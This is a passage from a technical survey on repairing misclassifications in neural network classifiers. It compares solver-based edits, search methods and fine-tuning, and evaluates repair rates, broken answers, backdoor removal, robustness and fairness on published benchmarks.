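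Numerically, 3.8 = 0.08 × 1.5 + 0.92 × 4, so the lead at 3.8 is always 0.08 times the lead at 1.5 plus 0.92 times the lead at 4. If the leads at 1.5 and 4 are both negative, the lead at 3.8 must be negative too. To prove that a problem has no solution, linear programming solvers similarly find multipliers that combine the constraints into a contradiction.

The multipliers also show which examples conflict, and SMT solvers such as Z3 can list a group of constraints that can't all hold. The engineer should check the labels of those examples first. The input (1, 0.9) lies directly between (1, 0) and (1, 1), so its label may be wrong.

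### Removing examples or freeing more weights

If the labels are right, the engineer can remove an example, but removing one that the network already classifies correctly can mean that every repair misclassifies it. Without (1, 0), the last-layer problem has solutions. In all of them, class 1's lead is positive when N3 is 3.8 and negative when it is 4, so the lead is also positive at 1.5, N3's value for (1, 0), and that input moves to class 1. Removing (1, 0.9) leaves one error uncorrected but does no other harm.

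NNrepair's last-layer constraints often had no solution when Usman and colleagues let the solver change more weights or used more examples. The added examples are the more likely cause, because each one adds constraints, which can only shrink the set of acceptable edits and sometimes leave none. Letting the solver change another weight can't remove a solution, because it can leave that weight as it was. In inner-layer repair, however, allowing changes to the weights into another neuron can cause a conflict if the method also requires that neuron to match an activation pattern.

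When no solution exists, letting the solver change another weight can create one. In the earlier last-layer repair of (0.6, 1), changing only the weight from N3 to y1 could not give every input a margin of 0.5. Raising that weight by 0.16 and the weight from N2 to y1 by 0.9 gives every input that margin. The second change helps (0.6, 1) and does not affect the class 0 inputs, because N2 is off for them.

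### Replacing constraints with penalties

A solver can also return a partial repair if some constraints become penalties. Each failing input gets an extra unknown, its shortfall, which measures how far the correct class falls below the required margin. The solver then minimises

size of the edit + C × (sum of the shortfalls),

where the engineer chooses C. This is still a linear program if the edit's size is its L1 or L∞ norm.

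Suppose the failing inputs are (0.6, 1) and (1, 0.9), the margin is 0.1, and only the weight from N3 to y1 may change. The passing inputs keep their strict constraints. The table shows how the solution depends on C.

| C | Change to the weight | Lead of class 1 on (0.6, 1) | Lead of class 1 on (1, 0.9) | Lead of class 0 on (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.119 | 0.10 | −1.45 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.433 | 1.11 | −0.25 | 0.10 |

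Both settings correct (0.6, 1) and neither corrects (1, 0.9). With the larger penalty, the input that can't be fixed makes the solver push the weight as far as the passing inputs allow, which removes most of the safety margin on (1, 0). After a penalised run, the engineer can remove the inputs that still fail and solve again with strict constraints.

### Editing another layer, or several at once

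Editing the second hidden layer instead of the last doesn't resolve the conflict either. Class 1's score exceeds class 0's by 4N2 − 0.5N3, so the network chooses class 0 only if the sum entering N3 is more than eight times the sum entering N2, and class 1 only if it is less. Both sums are linear in N0 and N1, so a straight line would have to separate the two classes on a graph of N0 against N1. There, the class 0 inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1) are at (0, 0.5) and (1, 1.5), and the class 1 inputs (1, 0.9) and (0, 1) are at (0.8, 1.4) and (2, 1). The segment joining the class 0 points crosses the segment joining the class 1 points, so no straight line can separate the classes.

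Changing both layers does work. One solution makes five changes:

- N0→N3 goes from −0.5 to −1.
- N1→N3 goes from 3 to 1.
- N3 gains a bias of −0.5.
- N3→y1 goes from 1.5 to 8.
- y0 gains a bias of 0.5.

The network then classifies all seven inputs used so far correctly, including (0.6, 1). But it also moves every input (1, x1) with x1 between about 0.083 and 0.917 from class 0 to class 1. With enough freedom, a solver can satisfy an example whose label differs from its neighbours' by changing how the network classifies the neighbours too.

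3M-DNN, the multi-layer tool from Refaeli and Katz, has to choose target values for the neurons where it splits the network. Its greedy search starts with the original values, tries moving each neuron up or down by 0.5, and keeps the move that gives the smallest total edit. The search shifts a neuron by the same amount for every example, so it can't raise the neuron's value for one failing input and lower it for another.

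Refaeli and Katz tested this on a digit classifier with six hidden layers of 20 neurons each, measuring the size of each edit by its largest weight change. The table compares averages over 2,000 single-image repairs and 2,000 two-image repairs.

| Images repaired | Layers edited | Largest weight change | Accuracy after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.0307 | 93.94% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.0305 | 93.97% |
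| 2 | 1 | 0.0464 | 91.63% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.0459 | 91.78% |

Freeing a second layer made almost no difference. The single-layer method usually finished within a minute, while the two-layer search took longer and was limited to 1,000 seconds. In one trial with three layers and a one-hour limit, the largest change was 0.251 and accuracy was 88.6%. Freeing a third layer can't make the smallest possible edit larger, so the search probably missed smaller edits.

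Every single-layer problem in these experiments had a solution, so the results don't show how often adding a second layer would make a repair possible when one layer isn't enough. They do suggest that hoping for a smaller edit is a poor reason to add a second layer.

### One expert for each class

NNrepair builds a separate expert for each class, so a digit classifier has ten experts, each a copy of the network with its own edit. Conflicts are less likely this way because the problem for each class has fewer constraints than a joint repair would.

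The conflict can return when NNrepair combines the experts. Suppose the small network's class 1 expert is repaired using only inputs that belong in class 1. Raising the N3-to-y1 weight from 1.5 to 2.1 corrects (1, 0.9) but also moves (1, 0) and (1, 1) to class 1. If the class 0 expert is the network without this change, it assigns all three inputs to class 0.

NNrepair trusts each expert only about its own class. If exactly one expert assigns an input to its own class, NNrepair accepts that answer. If none does, it uses the original network's answer. Usman and colleagues tested three rules for cases in which several experts claim the input:

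- **Fallback** uses the original network's answer.
- **Confidence** chooses the expert with the highest score for its own class.
- **Voting** chooses the claimed class that the most other experts also predict.

In the example, fallback classifies (1, 0) and (1, 1) correctly but misclassifies (1, 0.9). Confidence classifies only (1, 0.9) correctly, because the class 1 expert has the higher score on all three inputs.

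A fourth option merges the edits into one network. In last-layer repair, each expert changes the weights that feed a different class score, so NNrepair applies all the edits together. In inner-layer repair, several experts may change the same weight, and NNrepair averages their changes.

Merging can undo a repair. The earlier last-layer edit put class 1 ahead on (0.6, 1) by 5.945 to 5.905. If the class 0 expert had raised the weight from N3 to y0 by 0.05, merging the two changes would raise class 0's score to 6.065 and bring the error back. Averaging can also undo a repair. If one expert changes the weight from N1 to N2 by −0.4 and another by 0.1, the average change is −0.15, which is not enough to turn N2 off on (1.5, 2).

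Usman and colleagues also tried removing weak experts before combining the rest. NNrepair keeps an expert only if its F1 score on the training data is higher than the original network's. The F1 score combines precision (the share of inputs assigned to a class that belong there) with recall (the share of the class's inputs that the network classifies correctly).

The table shows how much the combination method matters in last-layer repair. The first network is an ordinary digit classifier. The second has a backdoor, and its repair included 50 normal passing inputs.

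| Method | Ordinary classifier, test digits | Backdoored classifier, marked digits |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 96.34% | 10.38% |
| Fallback | 95.79% | 10.38% |
| Voting | 95.72% | 10.38% |
| Confidence | 91.41% | 55.94% |
| Merging | 84.55% | 55.94% |
| F1 filter | 96.34% | 10.38% |

The methods that repaired the backdoor did the most damage to the ordinary classifier. Fallback probably failed on the backdoor because the expert for 7 still classified the marked digits as 7. This conflicted with the correct expert, so the decision fell to the original network, which also output 7.

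The F1 filter removed every expert in both cases, which prevented the damage but left the errors uncorrected. Only 600 of the roughly 60,000 training images carried the trigger, so an expert that corrected marked digits but misclassified some normal ones would have had a low F1 score. The filter worked better for inner-layer repair of the ordinary classifier, where it kept three experts and accuracy rose to 96.54% with three of the four methods of combining them.

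Running several experts also slows the classifier down. They share the layers before the edit, but each needs its own run from the edited layer onwards. Usman and colleagues measured the average slowdown over 10,000 digits:

| Repair | Running time compared with the original |
|---|---|
| Last layer | 1.04× |
| Inner layer, all experts | 7.76× |
| Inner layer, three experts | 3.07× |
| Merged | No measurable difference |

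Much of the inner-layer slowdown seems avoidable. NNrepair marked at most ten neurons in the edited layer as suspicious, so a better program could calculate the other neurons' outputs once and reuse them for every expert.

### Where NNrepair spends its time

Repair can be slow even when the solver is fast. NNrepair takes 15 to 60 minutes per expert to generate the constraints and under a minute to solve them, so producing ten experts one after another would take about 2.5 to 10 hours. Usman and colleagues point out that symbolic execution can process the examples in parallel, and for a single-layer edit an ordinary run of the network could replace symbolic execution.

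The solver can become too slow when an inner-layer problem leaves many neurons free to turn on or off, or when a linear program is very large. Some last-layer repairs of vision transformers time out because of the size of the linear program. Using fewer examples or allowing fewer weights to change may let the solver finish. Otherwise, the engineer can give up the solver's guarantee and search for an edit.

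### Searching for an edit

A search method tries many candidate edits, runs the network with each one and scores the results with a formula called a fitness function, which can measure anything the network does. A search can edit several layers at once because the unknown weight changes can multiply each other or change which neurons are on.

In their 2019 preprint, Sohn and colleagues gave Arachne this fitness function, which the search tries to maximise:

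(P + 1)/(L_fail + 1) + (K + 1)/(L_pass + 1)

Arachne searches by particle swarm optimisation, scoring 100 candidates at a time. The score uses the number of failing inputs the candidate corrects (P), the number of passing inputs it preserves (K), and the network's losses on the two groups (L_fail and L_pass). Each candidate moves partly in its previous direction and partly towards both the best position it has found and the best the whole group has found. The search stops after 100 rounds, or after ten without improvement.

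This function can give too little weight to the repair. With one failing and 200 passing inputs, correcting the failing one raises the fitness by at most 2. If the losses are averages, a rise in L_pass from 0.10 to 0.12 lowers the fitness by about 3.3, even if every passing input keeps its class. This may help explain why Arachne corrected a single image in only 20% to 63% of runs.

Sohn and colleagues replaced both the fitness function and the search in *Arachne*, a later revision of the preprint. Each correctly classified input now scores 1, and each misclassified one scores 1/(loss + 1). The fitness is the total for the passing inputs plus α times the total for the failing inputs, with α normally set to 10. Making the network more confident in a correct answer therefore no longer raises the fitness.

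The revised search is differential evolution, which also appears in the *Arachne* journal article. It produces each new candidate by adding a multiple of the difference between two existing candidates to a third. The new candidate replaces an old one only if it is at least as fit.

When no solution exists, a search may still return an edit that breaks correct answers. In the impossible last-layer repair, suppose the search can change only the weight from N3 to y1. Increasing that weight by 0.51 corrects (1, 0.9), which adds about 6.7 to the revised fitness when α is 10. It also breaks (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1.5, 2), but only narrowly, so together they lower the fitness by only about 1.25. The edit therefore scores higher than leaving the network unchanged, and nothing in the result indicates that a full repair was impossible.

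Sohn and colleagues report that the revised Arachne corrected 61.3% of unseen errors of the targeted types on average, compared with 10.2% for Apricot, a method that combines weight adjustment with further training. Apricot also took tens of times longer. They cut its additional training from 20 rounds to five to keep its running time manageable, so the comparison probably understates what Apricot can do.

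### Search across several layers

CARE searches for new weights for the neurons that it has identified by intervention, which can be in different layers. Sun and colleagues minimise

(1 − α) × (rate of unwanted behaviour) + α × (1 − accuracy).

The swarm has 20 candidates, all starting from the original weights. On a network that predicts income, with α set to 0.8, the search stopped after 17 rounds. The difference between men and women in the probability of a favourable prediction fell from 1.3 to 0.7 percentage points, and accuracy fell from 88% to 86%.

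CARE checks its final candidate and reports a failure if accuracy has dropped by more than three percentage points or the network still violates the requirement. Any search should include such a check, although a failed check doesn't prove that a repair is impossible.

Sun and colleagues compared CARE with NNrepair on backdoors in two image classifiers. CARE reduced the attack's success rate by 99.9% on average and accuracy by 1.5%, while NNrepair reduced them by 19.3% and 5.9%. The comparison favours CARE in two ways. First, CARE's fitness function, as they describe it, uses test images with the trigger added, and they also measure success on the test set. Second, an attack counts as unsuccessful even if the network chooses another wrong class, whereas NNrepair tries to restore the correct one.

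SHARPEN, the 2026 method from *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, searches with CMA-ES, which draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution, then moves and reshapes the distribution around the best ones. CMA-ES learns which weights should change together, which particle swarm optimisation doesn't do explicitly. SHARPEN minimises a weighted sum of the unwanted behaviour, the loss of accuracy, the difference from normal neuron outputs and the squared size of the edit.

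The table gives SHARPEN's average results as relative changes. The backdoor figures cover three types of trigger for each network, and the fairness figures cover five tests on two small networks.

| Problem | Network | Reduction in unwanted behaviour | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | VGG13 | 98.7% | −1.0% |
| Backdoor | ResNet18 | 99.97% | +4.7% |
| Backdoor | VGG16 | 91.9% | −5.3% |
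| Adversarial inputs | VGG13 | 95.0% | −0.7% |
| Adversarial inputs | ResNet18 | 99.8% | −0.4% |
| Unfairness | Two small networks | 78.1% | −1.8% |

One VGG16 repair removed almost the whole backdoor but lowered accuracy from 90.7% to about 80%, a drop that the VGG16 average does not show. As with CARE, the backdoor results measure only how often the network avoids the attacker's class. SHARPEN also used a clean copy of each backdoored network to guide the repair.

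SHARPEN averaged 80 seconds per backdoor, compared with 650 seconds for the linear programming method APRNN and 13,655 seconds for CARE. On VGG16, CARE took about 11 hours, mostly for localisation, and reduced the success rates of the three backdoors by less than 2% each, whereas APRNN reduced them by 81% to 88%.

At least one figure in this comparison must be wrong. A competing method, INNER, supposedly raised a network's accuracy by 19.86% from 86.89%, which would take it above 100%. The error makes INNER look better, so it doesn't explain SHARPEN's higher average scores.

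Replacing the search algorithm CMA-ES with RACOS, while editing the same neurons, increased the average reduction in unfairness from 78.1% to 87.4%, but it also increased the loss of accuracy from 1.8% to 3.0%.

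## Testing what the repair fixed and what it broke

After a solver or search returns an edit, the engineer must choose between the original classifier and the edited one. It helps to set the criteria before seeing any results. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* counts a repair as successful if the measure of unwanted behaviour falls to a chosen threshold and accuracy on clean data drops by no more than a chosen tolerance. Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues (2025), in *DeepProv*, apply a similar pair of checks to each candidate repair, although their repairs change neurons' outputs rather than weights.

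A full test has six steps:

1. Run the edited network on the repair set, in the form in which it will be deployed.
2. Run it on unseen failures of the targeted kind, to get the repair rate.
3. Run it on unrelated inputs, to get the break rate and the drawdown.
4. Compare the results class by class.
5. Attack the edited network and, if its answers affect people, check its fairness.
6. Make every choice between settings on a validation set, and use the test set once, at the end.

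The first step mostly catches bugs and rounding errors, but an edit found by search or from activation-pattern constraints can fail on part of the repair set even when there are no bugs or rounding errors.

### Comparing the two networks' answers

The engineer can run the original and repaired networks on the same inputs and look only at the inputs where their answers differ. An input whose answer hasn't changed is neither fixed nor broken, so it doesn't need a label. This makes it practical to test on a large collection of unlabelled inputs.

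In the small network, one edit changed the weight from N1 to N2 from −1.5 to −1.9. Holding x1 at 1 and raising x0 from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 gives 101 test inputs. The original and edited networks disagree on 18 of them, those with x0 from 0.58 to 0.75, and the edit moves all 18 from class 1 to class 0. One of them is (0.6, 1), which belongs in class 1, so the edit broke it. Another is (0.75, 1), which is the original failing input scaled by half and presumably belongs in class 0. The engineer would have to label the other 16 to know whether the edit did more good than harm. The much smaller edit of −0.0091 changes only the answer for (0.75, 1).

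### Turning rates into counts

The break rate covers far more inputs than the repair rate, so the two are easier to compare as counts. The table gives four of Ishimoto and colleagues' RepTran results as numbers of test images. Before repair, their classifiers got 9,118 of 10,000 test images right on CIFAR-100 and 8,634 of 10,000 on Tiny-ImageNet.

| Targeted errors | Number in test set | Repair rate | Fixed | Break rate | Broken | Broken per fix |
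|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, most common confusion | 21 | 95.2% | 20 | 0.9% | about 80 | 4 |
| CIFAR-100, false negatives, second-worst class | 25 | 92.8% | 23 | 2.4% | about 220 | 9 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, false positives, worst class | 25 | 14.4% | 4 | 1.2% | about 100 | 29 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, false negatives, second-worst class | 13 | 90.8% | 12 | 5.7% | about 490 | 42 |

In all 18 cases that Ishimoto and colleagues report, RepTran broke roughly four or more right answers for every targeted error it fixed. They call the trade-off reasonable because the break rate never exceeds 5.7% while the repair rate reaches 95.2%, but the counts are less reassuring than these rates. Arachne's break rates look much safer, but on the first target in the table it fixed 4 errors and broke about 18 right answers, a similar ratio.

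Counts also show how uncertain a rate is. If a repair fixes 20 of 21 test errors, a 95% confidence interval for the true repair rate runs from about 76% to almost 100%. If a test of n inputs finds no broken answers, the true break rate is, as a rule of thumb, probably below 3/n. Sotoudeh and Thakur found none among 5,466 points for their aircraft network, so the break rate is probably below 0.055% for points like those.

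### Net accuracy

A repair can also fix errors that it did not target, and neither rate includes them. The change in accuracy is

(all errors fixed − all right answers broken) / number of test inputs.

Ishimoto and colleagues measure repair rate, break rate and running time, so their results don't show whether accuracy rose or fell. In the first case in the table, the repair would have had to fix about 60 of the classifier's 861 errors outside the targeted group, or 7%, for accuracy to stay level. In the last case, it would have had to fix about 480 of 1,353, or 35%, which seems much less likely.

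Net accuracy is not enough either, because it can stay level while many answers change. You et al. tested Editable Training, which retrains a network with a modified objective, on an object classifier with 65.54% accuracy. It fixed 36.49% of the errors (about 1,260 images) and broke correct answers on about 12.4% of the 10,000 test images (about 1,240). Accuracy rose by only about 0.2 points, although a quarter of the answers had switched between right and wrong. You et al. calculate the break rate as a share of all test images. As a share of the images that the network originally got right, it is about 19%.

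They also found that large repairs rarely preserve accuracy. Across all the methods and datasets they could combine, only 11 of 63 cases fixed more than 5% of the errors without reducing accuracy.

### When breaking more than it fixes is acceptable

A repair that breaks four answers for each one it fixes may still be worth using if the errors it fixes are more harmful than the ones it introduces. Suppose a driving system reads some stop signs as speed limits, and the repair corrects this but makes the system confuse a few types of parking sign. Most engineers would accept that. Not counting any untargeted errors it also fixed, the first repair in the table is worthwhile if a targeted error is more than four times as harmful as an average broken answer. For the last repair, a targeted error would have to be more than 40 times as harmful.

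Errors introduced by a repair can do more harm than errors the model already had. You et al. give the example of doctors who have learned where a diagnostic model tends to go wrong. If an update introduces unfamiliar errors, the doctors may trust the model in those cases and misdiagnose patients.

The engineer can sometimes reduce the damage by running the original and repaired networks together. You and colleagues tried five ways of doing this, including averaging the two networks' class probabilities. On a face classifier, combining the networks reduced the repair's side effects on fairness, robustness and previously correct answers, while accuracy stayed fairly high. But averaging requires running both networks on every input, and it can bring back an error if the original network was very confident in the wrong answer. They also point out that these methods reduce the side effects without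 explaining why repairs cause them.

### Looking class by class

The severity of the 490 or so broken answers on Tiny-ImageNet depends on how they are distributed across classes. The test set has 50 images for each of 200 classes, so an even spread would mean two or three broken answers per class, but if they are concentrated, the network could lose the ability to recognise almost ten classes.

For each class, the engineer should check both recall and precision. A repair for false negatives can easily raise recall by assigning more images of every kind to the class, which lowers precision. This may explain why RepTran's break rate in Ishimoto and colleagues' results averaged 2.6% for false negatives, but 1.2% for false positives and 0.75% for confusions between two classes. Ishimoto and colleagues do not report which classes the broken images moved to, so this explanation remains a guess.

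### Robustness and fairness

Some side effects of repair don't appear in ordinary test results. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability based Neural Network Repair*, warn that repair methods can leave a network with uneven accuracy across classes or make it easier to fool with small changes to the input. They designed their method, INNER, to avoid both problems.

You et al. measured such effects for 16 methods. To test robustness, they attacked each network with small changes to the images and recorded how often the attacks succeeded. To test fairness, they measured how much the network's confidence in the favourable answer differed between two groups of people. They did this separately for people who should and should not get that answer, then averaged the two differences. The table gives their results for five methods on a face classifier, with race as the protected attribute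 and 1,976 test images. The first two columns of figures show relative changes, where a decrease is an improvement.

| Method | Attack success rate | Unfairness | Right answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3M-DNN | −11.2% | +44.1% | 64 |
| I-REPAIR | −6.0% | +8.9% | 114 |
| CARE | −1.1% | −4.1% | 36 |
| INNER | −0.1% | −33.7% | 28 |
| Arachne | +1.5% | +11.4% | 3 |

3M-DNN improved robustness the most but had the worst effect on fairness, so testing only one of these properties would be misleading. The relative changes in unfairness look large because unfairness was low to begin with. For example, 3M-DNN's 44% increase was from 0.020 to 0.029 on a scale from 0 to 1.

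INNER's effect on robustness varied between networks. It raised the attack success rate from about 81% to 99.7% on a digit classifier, but lowered it by 11% on a classifier of everyday objects. The study by You and colleagues used each method's recommended settings, and tuning might have avoided the worse result. Even so, a repaired network still needs to be tested for robustness, even when a published paper claims that the repair method preserves it.

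The attack has to use new adversarial images made for the repaired network. Images made for the original network exploit its weights, so even a small edit may stop some of them from working while leaving the network just as easy to attack with new ones.

In one kind of fairness test, the engineer changes only a protected attribute and checks whether the classifier's answer changes. The test needs no labels and also works on made-up people, so it isn't limited to the available data. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* reports an improvement of up to 93.16% over the whole input space. Fairness can also be part of the repair itself. *FairFLRep* (2025) uses fairness constraints both to choose which weights to change and to find their new values, and in its experiments both stages contributed.

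Ishimoto and colleagues acknowledge that their measures may not capture robustness, fairness or safety. RepTran's side effects of these kinds are therefore unknown.

### Choosing settings without using the test set

Most repair methods have several settings, and trying them all on the test set makes the best one look better than it is. Suppose eight settings have no real effect, and their measured changes in accuracy vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. If these changes are independent, the best setting will show a gain of about 0.14 points on average.

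You et al. criticise earlier papers for using the test set to choose repairs and, in some cases, using part of it to make them. In their own study, they split the digit images into 54,000 for training, 6,000 for validation, 5,000 for repair and 5,000 for the final test. They used the validation images to select the best repaired network and repeated each experiment three times.

Repeated runs matter because a random search returns a different edit each time. Ishimoto and colleagues ran each method five times and counted the test images that only one method broke in all five runs. RepTran had 137 such images, while a version of PRoViT that combines fine-tuning with a linear program had 525. They conclude that RepTran is far more conservative, but PRoViT's average break rate was 20% lower than RepTran's. This is probably because PRoViT breaks much the same images every time, while RepTran's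 random search breaks different ones, so few are broken in all five runs. An engineer deploys only one of these networks, so the relevant figures are the ones for that network.

### NNrepair's results

Usman and colleagues tested NNrepair on digit classifiers and on classifiers of everyday objects from the CIFAR-10 dataset. The table gives the best result in their summary for each network and type of repair. Gains and changes are in percentage points.

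| Network and targeted inputs | Accuracy before | Gain, inner layer | Change on normal inputs | Gain, last layer | Change on normal inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, weaker network | 96.34% | +0.20 | – | 0.00 | – |
| Digits, stronger network | 98.89% | +0.02 | – | 0.00 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.04% | +0.03 | – | +0.16 | – |
| Digits with backdoor trigger | 10.38% | +1.81 | −0.01 | +45.56 | −3.11 |
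| CIFAR-10 with backdoor trigger | 15.89% | +0.81 | +0.02 | +3.77 | −0.61 |
| Adversarial digits | 28.37% | +3.87 | −4.15 | +10.40 | −3.14 |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 35.96% | +0.34 | −0.07 | +0.27 | −0.27 |

Ordinary accuracy improved by only 2 to 20 correct answers on 10,000 test images. Even a gain of 20 could be due to chance, depending on how many answers changed. If the repair fixed 20 errors and broke nothing, the gain is almost certainly real, but if it fixed 220 and broke 200, chance alone could easily explain the difference. Usman and colleagues do not report how many errors the repairs fixed or how many they introduced.

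The table has zeros for last-layer repair because the F1 filter had removed every expert, not because the repair was harmless. Without the filter, the weaker digit network lost up to 11.79 points and the stronger one at most 0.07.

The backdoor repair on digits is NNrepair's clearest success. It raised accuracy on marked digits from 10.38%, about what a network would get by always answering "7", to 55.94%. The repaired network classified about 4,560 more marked digits correctly and about 310 fewer normal ones. If all errors are equally bad, the repair is worthwhile when more than about 6% of inputs carry the trigger. But an attacker decides when to use a trigger, so an engineer might want the repair even if marked images are very rare. Still, the repaired network misclassified 44% of marked digits, and on CIFAR-10 the best repaired network misclassified about 80% of marked images.

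The same calculation is less favourable for adversarial digits. The last-layer repair is worthwhile if more than about 23% of inputs are adversarial, and the inner-layer repair only if more than about 52% are. Usman and colleagues also appear to have tested the repair on the same adversarial images they created before it. If so, the gain of 10.40 points shows better resistance to attacks made before the repair, and a new attack on the repaired network might succeed as often as before.

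Usman and colleagues chose the best combination of settings by its test results, from as many as 32 combinations for some networks, which can inflate the reported gains. Their appendix also gives accuracy on the training data, which allows a partial check. Choosing by training accuracy would have given the same gains of 0.20 points on the weaker digit network, 0.16 on CIFAR-10 and 10.40 on adversarial digits. The gain from inner-layer repair on adversarial digits would have been 3.62 points instead of 3.87, and the stronger digit network would have lost 0.01 points instead of gaining 0.02. Choosing by test results therefore seems to have inflated these gains only slightly.

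Ordinary training accuracy would have been a bad guide for repairing the digit backdoor. So few training images carried the trigger that the combinations with the highest training accuracy fixed nothing. A validation set for a backdoor repair needs enough images with the trigger to show whether the backdoor is gone.

The figures for inner-layer repair on adversarial CIFAR-10 are inconsistent. The summary and the published conference version both give a best gain of 0.34 points, but one appendix table gives 1.80 with ten normal passing inputs, and another includes a gain of 2.00 with none. The 0.34 and 2.00 figures both come from a set of results that is itself inconsistent. If the filter kept all ten experts, as the appendix states, turning it on could not have changed anything, yet the results with and without it differ.

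The results behind the gain of 1.80 don't have this problem, so that figure is probably the most reliable of the three. With it, inner-layer repair beats last-layer repair on these images by about 1.5 points instead of 0.07. The gain came with a loss of 0.36 points on normal images.

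## Repair compared with fine-tuning and retraining

An engineer with a few dozen misclassified images can also try to correct the errors by ordinary training, either fine-tuning the existing network or retraining on the original data with the failing examples added. Most experiments that compare repair with further training test only fine-tuning, although some researchers call it retraining.

Researchers use "fine-tuning" and "retraining" loosely. Sohn and colleagues use "retraining" for a few rounds of training on 205 images, starting from the existing weights, which is fine-tuning. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Repairing Deep Neural Networks Based on Behavior Imitation*, use "fine-tuning" for a particle swarm search over selected neurons and for solver-based repair. Their claim that fine-tuning generally does better than retraining is therefore mostly about repair.

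### Fine-tuning the small network

Fine-tuning depends heavily on the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. In the small network, the two classes are tied on the failing input (1.5, 2), so the usual logarithmic loss gives each a probability of 0.5. One step of gradient descent on this input changes each weight by

learning rate × 0.5 × (rate at which the weight raises class 0's lead).

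For the weight from N1 to N2, the last factor is −11, so a learning rate of 0.001 lowers the weight by 0.0055. The same step also changes the other eleven weights. The table shows the network after one step at three learning rates.

| Learning rate | Lead of class 0 on (1.5, 2) | Lead of class 1 on (0.6, 1) | Lead of class 1 on (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 1.80 | 9.00 |
| 0.001 | 0.55 | 1.54 | 8.80 |
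| 0.01 | 4.48 | −0.83 | 6.95 |
| 0.1 | 18.8 | −8.7 | −5.8 |

All three steps correct the failing input, but the step with a learning rate of 0.1 makes the network misclassify the passing input (0, 1). With 0.01, the network still gets all four passing inputs right but misclassifies (0.6, 1), so the engineer would notice this error only by testing an input outside the repair set. The smallest step causes no new errors in the table.

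### Hard photographs

Sotoudeh and Thakur compared PRDNN, which solves a linear program to edit one layer, with two kinds of fine-tuning. The main one trained every layer until the network classified the whole repair set correctly. The other trained one layer, penalised large changes, and stopped when accuracy began to fall on a held-out quarter of the repair set.

The table gives their results for SqueezeNet and 752 unusual photographs. The original network classified 18.6% of these photographs correctly. The batch size is the number of images used for each training step.

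| Method | Repair set correct | Drawdown (points) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRDNN, best layer | 100% | 5.3 | 8.5 minutes |
| Fine-tuning, batches of 2 | 100% | 15.4 | 1.4 hours |
| Fine-tuning, batches of 16 | 100% | 13.4 | 2.6 hours |
| Cautious fine-tuning, best layer | 18–19% | −0.4 | 2 to 3 minutes |

Sotoudeh and Thakur measured drawdown on about 500 ordinary photographs. The network lost roughly 27 correct answers after repair with PRDNN and 67 to 77 after fine-tuning. PRDNN also had the lower drawdown with 100, 200 and 400 photographs in the repair set. Its advantage in this experiment is too large and consistent to be due to chance.

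The difference in time is less convincing. The 8.5 minutes cover only the layer that turned out best, and the engineer has to repair the others to find it. Repairing all ten layers took 4 hours and 10 minutes in sequence, or 1 hour and 26 minutes in parallel, which is about as long as fine-tuning. These times were also measured on CPUs. GPUs would speed up both methods, so the times may not show which would be faster today.

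Fine-tuning might also have done less damage with better-chosen examples. The network already classified about 140 of the 752 photographs correctly, but these came from the same unusual collection as the rest. The repair set had no photographs like the ordinary ones on which Sotoudeh and Thakur measured drawdown. Mixing some ordinary photographs into the training examples is a standard way to reduce forgetting, and PRDNN could have used them as constraints.

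The cautious version of fine-tuning barely changed the network. It stopped because training on some of the photographs soon made the network worse on the ones held back, which fits Sotoudeh and Thakur's remark that these images have no common feature. If that is right, both PRDNN and the main version of fine-tuning largely made a separate correction for each of the 752 photographs, and neither would help much with other photographs of this kind.

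### Foggy digits

Fine-tuning did much better against fog, which is a shared cause of failure. Sotoudeh and Thakur tested repairs along lines from clear digits to foggy ones. PRDNN's constraints covered every point on each line, while fine-tuning used randomly chosen points, equal in number to the corners PRDNN used. The table shows the gain on 10,000 unseen foggy digits and the drawdown on clear ones, both in percentage points.

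| Method | Gain, 10 lines | Drawdown, 10 lines | Gain, 100 lines | Drawdown, 100 lines | Time, 100 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRDNN, second layer | 30.7 | 1.3 | 42.9 | 2.4 | 656 s |
| PRDNN, last layer | 32.1 | 5.7 | 46.0 | 5.9 | 18.4 s |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.01 | 27.5 | 8.3 | 60.0 | 3.2 | 1.6 s |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.05 | 4.2 | 56.0 | 37.7 | 31.4 | 3.1 s |

With 100 lines and the lower learning rate, fine-tuning correctly classified 1,400 more foggy digits and 270 more clear ones than last-layer repair, in less than a tenth of the time. Compared with second-layer repair, it correctly classified about 1,700 more foggy digits but about 80 fewer clear ones. Sotoudeh and Thakur describe fine-tuning's generalisation as slightly better in some scenarios, which understates its lead of 14 to 17 percentage points on the foggy digits.

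With only ten lines, fine-tuning improved accuracy on foggy digits less than PRDNN did and reduced accuracy on clear ones more. Solving a linear program, as PRDNN does, may therefore be safer when examples are scarce.

With the higher learning rate and 50 lines, fine-tuning got stuck with the network performing no better than chance, and it continued for half an hour before reaching its limit of 1,000 rounds. Sotoudeh and Thakur give this sensitivity to the learning rate as a major reason to prefer a linear program, which doesn't need one.

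But a bad learning rate is easy to detect in a case like this. Each successful run took about three seconds or less, so an engineer could try ten learning rates in under a minute and pick the best one on a validation set. Some tools adjust such settings automatically. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (2025) describes one, AutoTrainer, which continues training an existing model with corrected settings. The search becomes a burden when each run takes hours, as it did with the photographs.

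PRDNN proved that the network was correct for every amount of fog on the chosen lines, whereas fine-tuning guaranteed nothing about the points between its samples. An engineer who needs that proof could fine-tune the network, check the corners of each line, add any misclassified corners to the training examples, and fine-tune again. Sotoudeh and Thakur did not test this combination.

### The aircraft safety rule

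On the aircraft collision-avoidance network, PRDNN left 290 of the 5,466 unseen violations of the safety rule uncorrected and made no correct answers wrong. Fine-tuning, which Sotoudeh and Thakur stopped after 78 minutes, left 216 uncorrected but made 650 correct answers wrong. It also increased the errors on the repair set from 3 to 181.
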